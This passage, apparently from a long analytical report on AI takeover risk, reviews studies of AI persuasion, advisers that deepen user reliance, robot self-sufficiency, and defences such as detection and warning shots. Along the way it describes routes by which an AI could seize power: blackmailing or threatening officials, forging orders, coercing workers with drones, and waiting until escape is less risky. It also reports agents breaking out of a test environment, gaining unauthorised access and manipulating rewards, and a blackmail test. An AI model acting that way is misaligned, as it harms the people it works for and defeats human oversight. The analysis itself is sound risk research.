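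Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. These results come from single text conversations between strangers, with participants who had volunteered for paid surveys. Someone who consults the same system every day might respond quite differently.

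### From a changed opinion to a costly act

An AI system that needs people's help has to change what they do, and experiments suggest that this is a different skill from changing what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Talking with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from supporters. AI may therefore be better at getting sympathisers to act than at turning opponents into helpers.

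The study with the debaters also let participants give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

People give up very little by signing a petition or giving away a few pence, and a political campaign can win over any voters, as long as there are enough of them. But a system that needs a password or a signature often needs it from a particular person. Suppose it could talk one employee in 1,000 into handing over a password. In a company where 10,000 people have the password, at least one would almost certainly agree, but an attempt to corrupt that many employees would not stay secret for long. If only five people have it, the chance that at least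 one would agree is about 0.5%.

Researchers can't ethically try to make real officials betray their offices, so the evidence on whether people would do such things is indirect. The best known comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks that, unknown to them, were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum voltage. Obedience depended partly on how legitimate the experimenter seemed and how far away he was. An AI system can't stand in the room, and it would probably have to impersonate a superior to seem legitimate. Milgram's participants also had no reason to think they were risking prison.

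Deception can produce more compliance when a system has time to build trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day experiment modelled on romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online and take their money through fake investments. Participants trusted an AI agent more than a human operator, and 46% did what the agent asked, compared with 18% for the human. In real scams, some people send large sums to someone they have never met. But scammers can contact thousands of people and concentrate on those who respond. A system that needs the help of one particular official can't do this.

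Manipulative tricks don't reliably help. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, and treat deception as one form of it. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read information cards.

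When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. The extra tactics did not make it more effective in those conversations, but they helped on one measure in the investment task. On a different measure in the health task, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, but the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries, so a tactic that works on one group may fail on another.

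People can learn to resist AI persuasion to some extent. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model during its training. The lesson cut by 42% the odds that AI would persuade them, but the result only just reached statistical significance.

Threats work better than mass persuasion when a system needs help from a particular person, such as someone with access it lacks. The system has to know something the target fears, and the target has to believe both that it would carry out the threat and that obeying would end the matter. Anthropic's blackmail test could not show how often a real executive would give in. Some people would, but others would confess or call the police, which would alert other people to the threat. Even those who gave in would keep looking for a way out, so threats are better for getting a single act than for lasting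 cooperation.

### Advice that people come to rely on

A person who trusts a system's advice may do what it wants without a bribe, a lie or a threat. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who starts using an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and after a year can't find the way alone. The assistant now chooses the route, though the driver's goals haven't changed.

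Oberman's model describes reliance with one number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η measures how strongly a message builds the user's reliance on the adviser, as flattery might, and δ is the rate at which that reliance fades. The adviser can only talk, and its reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. The second option lowers approval now but raises it later, because people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them higher.

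In Oberman's numerical example, sending a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance does not fade, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If the adviser sends the message at the start of a 15-round session, the later gains are worth about 0.097 units, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session they are worth 0.102, which is more. One extra round therefore changes the adviser's best strategy, even though the adviser itself is the same.

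The person in the example wants to do a hard but worthwhile task, and the adviser can direct them to an easy, worthless one. If the relationship has no end, the adviser keeps building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. At that level of reliance, the person can no longer be sure of getting more than 53% of the value they could have got alone.

Oberman concludes that a safety check at an AI adviser's launch can't limit how much control a person eventually loses, because reliance on the adviser grows afterwards. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence does limit further loss. Wiping its memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses what the person has already done on its advice.

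These are mathematical results about a simple model, and Oberman did not test them on real users. The model assumes that greater reliance brings more approval and that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. In the model, the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, and never uses the advice to make a better plan of their own. The model also leaves out the possibility that people's wants change or that they lose skills they no longer practise.

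Treating reliance as a single number is a serious limitation when studying takeover. A minister who accepts 90% of a system's routine suggestions would not have a 90% chance of accepting a suggestion to give it command of the army. A system is more likely to gain influence through advice on decisions that look ordinary, such as which supplier to use, whom to promote or which warning to investigate first. Over time, it could influence many such decisions without making a request that seemed strange. An adviser could also gain this influence without wanting power, since the one in Oberman's model seeks only approval. AI could gain influence in a similar way, on a much larger scale, as society gradually delegates decisions to it.

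### Allies who already have power

Getting help would be much easier if a system needed only a few people. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems and robots replaced those people and obeyed one leader, that leader could stage a coup with little or no human support. A coup might not need the whole army either, since some have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

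Part of this argument also applies when an AI system seeks power for itself. Once machines do the work of soldiers and officials, people can no longer stop a seizure of power by refusing to take part, whether a human or an AI system leads it. A misaligned system might even have an advantage over a human leader. The leader has to make sure the AI workforce is loyal, whereas copies of one system may already share its goals. But the copies may not cooperate if each cares only about its own task.

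An AI system lacks the authority that comes with a leader's office. A president can order the armed forces to buy AI systems that put presidential orders first, and many officials would treat the order as legitimate. A company's chief executive can decide what its next model will be trained to do. People who learned that their orders came from an AI system acting on its own would have a strong reason to disobey, so the system would have to forge orders, advise the people who give them, or find an ally among those people.

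An ambitious leader could be an AI system's most useful ally, because one person in the right office can replace thousands of accomplices. The system could offer the leader something they already want, such as a plan for staying in office or a way around the courts, so it would not need to persuade them to act against their own interests. The leader might think of the AI as a tool. This fits the petition experiments, in which AI was best at getting people to act on views they already held, although signing a petition is very different from seizing a country.

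Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup could succeed at first, but the systems might later take power from the leader. By then, the leader would have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have resisted the systems.

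## Doing without people: factories, robots and weapons

An AI system with money, computers and powerful allies would still need people to make its chips, run power stations and repair its servers. If it killed or fought these people before machines could replace them, it would eventually stop working.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) says this dependence would end once a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks such self-sufficiency is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

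### The work people still do

If 10% of a system's chips failed each year and nobody made new ones, it would have 59% of them left after five years and 35% after ten. It would probably lose its electricity much sooner, because most power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and storms bring down power lines. To last, and especially to grow, the system would need machines that could take over many jobs from people.

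| What the system needs | Work that machines would have to take over | What makes this slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running and repairing chip factories | Much of the know-how is unwritten, and tests take a long time |
| Electricity | Supplying, running and repairing power stations and lines | Repairs are varied and often in awkward places |
| Raw materials | Mining, refining and transport | The sites are scattered around the world |
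| Robots | Making motors and gearboxes, assembling and repairing robots | New factories take months or years to build |
| Everything else | The work of thousands of smaller suppliers | Companies have less reason to automate small markets |

Lee thinks the last few percent of this work will be the hardest to automate. A robot may be able to do 99% of a job, but someone still has to be there for the other 1%. If a factory needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people climb telephone poles or work in crawl spaces to connect cables. Lee therefore expects that even a society in which AI made all the high-level decisions would need millions of human workers, perhaps many more.

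He also doubts that AI systems would know everything they needed to. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that more capable systems will be better at learning by trial and error. Both replies are reasonable, but trial and error is slow in a chip factory. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so some mistakes take that long to show up.

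Repairs matter as much as production, because a population of robots can grow only if each robot contributes enough work to make more than one new robot before it wears out. Suppose 1,000 robots, working across all the mines and factories involved, can make 1,000 more in a year. If a robot lasts five years, about 200 of the original robots wear out that year, and the population reaches 1,800. If a robot lasts only one year, the new robots just replace the old ones. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. A population of such robots would shrink unless repairs were very quick and cheap.

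### What robots can do now

In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers. Another AI model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time.

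This was a proof of concept, which shows that a robot can do a job under certain conditions, but not whether it can do it cheaply, at full speed and for months, or who has to step in when something goes wrong. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts it counted or how fast the production line ran. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one attempt. If it refers to single brackets, the robot would fill a container with 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time.

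The model is also much better at some tasks than others. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the earlier model. It moved a hanging mug to a table in 75% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested several of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted ten new versions with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

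GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across the ten tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt. The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got a total of only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. The tests were also simulated, so they don't measure how often a real robot would break down.

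Results on real robots are weaker but improving fast. Playground, a company that tests robot-control systems, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing, mostly because of failed attempts, so a model that failed less often would be much faster and cheaper. Playground calculates that if progress continues for another year at the pace since September, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

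Three months is a short basis for a forecast, and forecasts about robots have been wrong for decades. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. They still think the recent evidence of progress is real.

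Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's robots are limited more by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. If poor control is the main problem, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is far behind the human body, particularly in its hands, energy use and durability. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* supports Cotra on one point. A roboticist had designed tasks, such as putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did them using only cameras, after learning from human demonstrations. Better software may do little to make robots more durable, however.

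AI models can also fail when controlling a robot in ways that they avoid in conversation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but when Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled the robot, it brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Such failures were often a sign that the models hadn't understood their surroundings. The researchers chose situations that would bring out failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results suggest that a company can't establish that a robot is safe by questioning the model that controls it.

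### How fast factories could make robots

The most detailed published estimates of future robot production come from Epoch AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) supposes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, creating almost unlimited demand, and estimates how many the world could be making per year by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate by end of 2030, cautious estimate | Yearly rate by end of 2030, higher estimate |
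|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The recent doubling time for humanoid robots is probably a poor guide to future growth, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

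The first constraint is building new factories, which takes six to nine months each in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

The scarcest components are precision gearboxes, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes about three million of one type a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so existing factories could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think gearbox production could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Politics could also limit the supply of robots. The United States recently moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk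 a humanoid across the room*, and many of the robot bodies that Western AI companies might use come from China.

Wartime production suggests that these rates are possible. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year. But even with huge government funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

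Even 10 million humanoids would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If they worked day and night at human speed and never broke down, they would work as many hours as about 42 million people on a 40-hour week. That might be enough to run the factories and power stations that AI needs most, but not the whole economy that supplies them.

Denain and Rivière assume human-run factories and leave out robots that build other robots, so their figures could be too low for a world with superhuman AI. *The industrial explosion* describes how that world might develop in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which makes them about twice as productive and their organisations about three times as well run. The number of people doing manual work also doubles, and together these changes raise physical output roughly tenfold within a few years. In the second stage,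 robots replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories doubles in size about once a year. In the third, very small machines can build almost anything.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure of one doubling a year by a different method, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Both estimates concern the speed of growth after machines have taken over the work, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen.

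Going from a million capable robots to a billion takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years if the number doubled every year, but 60 years if it doubled every six years, as the world's stock of robots most recently did. This difference is about as large as the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's, although neither based a forecast on this calculation.

A misaligned system might not have to cause this growth. Companies and governments already want robots, automated mines and more chip factories, and will build them if the technology works. A patient system could do its job until people had built the machines that made human workers unnecessary. Its dependence on people would then protect them only until automation was complete.

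### Could superhuman research find a shortcut?

The strongest argument for a much faster takeover comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding computing power to an AI system is far easier than evolving a larger brain. In three days, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game to a level where it could beat any human player. MIRI expects superintelligence to surpass people in science and military ability too, and thinks human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

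Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI develop this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is a mistake to judge what a superintelligence could do by the technology people know about. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be confident of losing but can't predict the winning moves. Living things also show that physics allows tiny machines that copy themselves from common materials, which no human factory can do. An AI system that learned to design such machines might not need millions of humanoid robots, or the gearboxes inside them.

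Cotra takes this possibility seriously. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that can replicate. She finds it hard to put a very low upper limit on the probability. Lee accepts enough clever AI would probably find something eventually but thinks it could take decades.

MIRI's three main premises are that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it would work much faster than people, and that these advantages would quickly turn into physical power. The first two are well supported, at least for many kinds of work. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But mathematicians can check a proof without experiments, while developing new physical technology usually requires them.

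Suppose a research project would take people ten years, with six years of thinking and four of experiments. If an AI thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years. Thinking a million times faster would save only another three weeks. If the AI that thinks 100 times faster also chooses its experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many, the project takes five and a half months. The argument depends much more on how few experiments a superintelligence would need than on how fast it could think.

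MIRI's examples give mixed evidence on whether AI could make discoveries with few new experiments. AlphaGo Zero could learn quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, but nobody can yet simulate a living cell that way. MIRI also cites AI's success at predicting protein structures, which relied on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over about five decades. But the AI system extracted an ability from those results that the scientists had never managed to get from them. Published research may contain other discoveries that need few new experiments.

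To run many experiments at once, a system would also need laboratories, materials, and people or robots to do the work, and each of these would give somebody a chance to notice the project. But it could hire laboratories without telling them the project's purpose, or do the research openly if people had asked it to develop medicines or new materials using the same methods.

Nobody has shown whether a fast route exists. The chess comparison is better evidence about who would win a contest between equally equipped opponents than about how quickly an AI system could equip itself, because a chess champion starts with a full set of pieces.

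### Coercing people instead of replacing them

A system that couldn't replace people might still be able to force them to work for it, which would require far fewer machines. In 2025 the world made about 1,000 drones for every humanoid robot, and drone production can grow faster because it doesn't need such specialised factories. Most of these drones are harmless, and armed ones still need people to load, charge and repair them. But a few people can keep many weapons working, and armies have strong reasons to reduce the number of people needed even further.

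An AI system could gain control of automated weapons by breaking into the computers that run them, or an army might already have put it in charge of them. It could also threaten mass harm in other ways. But some threats would be less believable if the system depended on the threatened country's power stations and chip factories, because attacking them would damage the system itself.

People could in turn threaten to cut off the system's electricity, but they might have to act together. Suppose ten countries host copies of the system, all ten would have to shut down their data centres to stop it, and each has an 80% chance of doing so despite the system's threat. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 11%. The system would have an advantage if it could threaten each government separately or reward some of them for holding back.

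An AI system that needs human labour might also get it by coercion. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes the decisions while people wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. They might have little choice if refusing meant being attacked. An AI system's need for workers is therefore a good reason for it to keep people alive, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay in control.

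It would still be hard to run a modern economy by force. A threatened technician can work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or wait for a chance to cut the power. An AI system would have to watch millions of workers whose jobs it couldn't do. AI makes that kind of surveillance much cheaper than it was for past dictatorships, but cameras won't always show whether a repair failed because of sabotage or bad luck.

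### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report examined how AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the work, also described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

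An AI system that tried to use nuclear war would have to cause huge numbers of weapons to be used, and several governments control those weapons separately. Even then, Vermeer's team could not find a plausible scenario in which nobody survived, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. A disease could come closer to killing everyone. But if one killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive, and the system would need some way to reach them. Making the planet uninhabitable would require enormous industrial production, which people would have years to notice and stop.

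The study also identified four things an AI system would need for any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, access to important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is what Cotra calls self-sufficiency, so the slow progress of robotics is also evidence about how soon a system could wipe people out and still keep running.

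RAND found that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about but did not rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger threat than the other two routes. According to The Sociable's summary of the study, AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction if somebody programmed it to and it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

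MIRI would object that a study of three known routes can't rule out one that only a superintelligence would think of. That is true, but the same objection applies to any evidence about what such a system could do. A more practical limitation is that RAND asked about extinction, which is much harder to cause than disempowerment. The 800,000 survivors of Vermeer's hypothetical disease could not govern the world. A system that relied on threats would not need or want to kill most people.

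### Human control of military decisions

Governments still largely decide how much access AI has to weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* notes that AI systems are entering military decision-making and areas that affect nuclear stability. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

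Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen last month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

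Human involvement in a strike can range from an officer spending an hour examining the evidence to one spending ten seconds approving a recommendation. If one AI system analyses the images, chooses the targets and writes the summary that the officer reads, the officer may have no independent way to find out that the system is wrong or lying.

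## What could stop an attempt

An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is a weak safeguard, but a system that tried to take power would also have to get past security teams, banks, police, armies and other AI systems. Its success could depend on how good those defences are. Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for noticing an attempt and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks. He thinks correction may well avert a catastrophe, but isn't guaranteed to.

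### Detecting and containing an attempt

People can't stop an attempt they don't know about, so a lot depends on how long a system can hide and from whom. It might pose as a person or work through a shell company, but weapons factories and large research programmes are much harder to hide.

After noticing an attempt, people have to cut off the system's access and take back whatever it has gained. If they noticed 80% of attempts in time and contained 90% of those, they would stop 72% of all attempts, but they would have only about a 4% chance of stopping ten in a row. An attempt they fail to stop may still fall far short of a takeover, but people would also need to make later attempts rarer by changing how they build and use AI systems.

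Carlsmith expects serious failures to prompt responses such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough failure might even lead to worldwide bans that seem impossible today. He points out that nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was wise, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. These examples are only partly encouraging, because nuclear plants are few and easy to find, and human cloning never promised large profits, whereas companies already earn billions from AI.

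### Warning shots

A warning shot is a contained failure that shows people a danger before it can cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects some warning shots, because weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. Early ones are the most useful because they leave more time to respond. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if AI progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should see signs of it well before it gets out of control. They would then presumably not keep building systems that failed in the same way.

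Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) gave that name to the July attack on Hugging Face. The term fits, because OpenAI's agents did or attempted three things that Carlsmith had listed in 2021 as behaviour that should make people "sit up straight": breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating rewards.

He still thinks relying on warnings is too optimistic. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the penalties may teach it which lies those are. OpenAI tried a cruder fix when it wiped its agents' first message board, but that worked for only a few days.

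More capable systems may also make fewer visible mistakes. Suppose this year's systems make 100 attempts to gain power and people detect 90 of them. The next generation is better at judging its chances, so it makes only 20 attempts, and people detect 5. Detected attempts have fallen from 90 to 5, but undetected attempts have risen from 10 to 15. People might conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and that better models had fixed the problem.

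The most worrying possibility is that systems learn the danger of getting caught almost as soon as they learn the benefits of power, which would give people hardly any warning. The July agents are evidence against this, since they were excellent hackers who made little effort to hide from people. But a system that has reason to wait could still behave well for years after its release. Carlsmith suggests that it might try to take power only when something else, such as disruption caused by other AI systems, made an attempt less risky.

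Competition is another obstacle, because some developers will think the risk is small or accept it for profit. If safety checks slow a careful company's progress by 20%, it loses a three-month lead over a careless rival after 15 months. NYU professor Justin Cappos calls this "the fundamental dilemma" in the university's *What Went Wrong*, because competitive pressure gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own.

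Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem remains unsolved. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would help people respond. But AI is improving so fast that they may have only months to respond.

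### Does intelligence bring power?

A very intelligent system might struggle to gain power, largely regardless of anyone's defences. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence were simply the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

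In a reply to the essay, a reader argues that thousands of nearly identical copies could combine abilities that human societies spread across many people, such as scientific knowledge and an understanding of politics. Trevithick's story partly supports this reply. Patel himself says that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire, even though Trevithick died poor. A large population of AI copies might be more like Britain than like Trevithick, but it would still lack legal authority and would have to get it from people or do without it.

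In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity did, but over decades and under human control. The essay argues that each stage of this change limits its speed: new methods have to become products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

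Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They think that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". One well-known method is to give each program access only to what its job requires.

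They also argue that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so the right comparison is between AI systems and people who use AI. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan separates three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess, the limit is computation, and machines can go far beyond it. In medical research, the limit is often missing knowledge, which has to come from experiments. In writing, the limit is in the task itself. Narayanan thinks most tasks are not like chess.

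AI is still spreading through the economy fairly slowly, as they predicted. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which a quarter of US businesses use AI. But the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside a test, contradicts their claim that risks arise only at deployment. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against a system that gains power inside the company that built it.

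The same attack gives mixed evidence about control. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented much of it, and neither requires a scientific breakthrough. Yet a leading AI company failed to provide them, even after several warnings. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) presents its position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. It says the safety community has mostly treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

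Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think good forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was 20 points in spring 2025.

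A tie is still compatible with the prediction, since both sides would perform equally well if they had reached the same limit. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next year, the prediction will have failed. A system that could forecast governments' reactions much better than people could would also be much better at choosing when to attempt a takeover.

The other prediction was that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten elite debaters at changing opinions, which makes the prediction less plausible. But it remains largely untested, because nobody has run a comparable contest on persuading people to do things that would seriously harm them.

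The biggest challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view may come from AI research itself. In the guide, they wrote that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that such self-improvement would make this more likely. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, though it does not show that recursive self-improvement has happened.

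### The limits of long-range strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman focus on the ability to plan far ahead. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as leading a company for a decade. People can test a bridge design before building it, but can judge a company's strategy only by carrying it out.

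Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they argue that to take over, it would have to defeat people helped by powerful AI with short-term goals. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. They doubt that the AI-run company would have much advantage, because the distant future is hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Complex weather models, for example, easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for later dates.

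Swedish army entrance tests offer some evidence that raw cognitive skill is not the key to leadership. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. If cognitive skill were the key, Barak and Edelman would expect executives to come from the top 0.1%.

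Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan had a 1% chance of ruining it, about 37% of attempts would survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004% would survive 1,000. A system rewarded only at the end of a 1,000-step plan would almost never receive a reward.

These arguments have some force, and they fit METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgement. But if the length of the tasks agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in less than three years it would grow from a working week to ten years of work. The trend may not last that long, and it covers only work that people can check.

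The comparison with Swedish executives is also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Chess is a less reassuring precedent. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a chess program regularly beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that the human is presumably superfluous now. Human chief executives could eventually become superfluous too.

A system might not need an excellent ten-year plan to gain power. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel at hacking and technological research, both of which can bring power quickly. They are right that an AI with only short-term goals can't aim to take over the world, but the July agents were only trying to pass a test and still broke into another company.

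### AI systems as defenders

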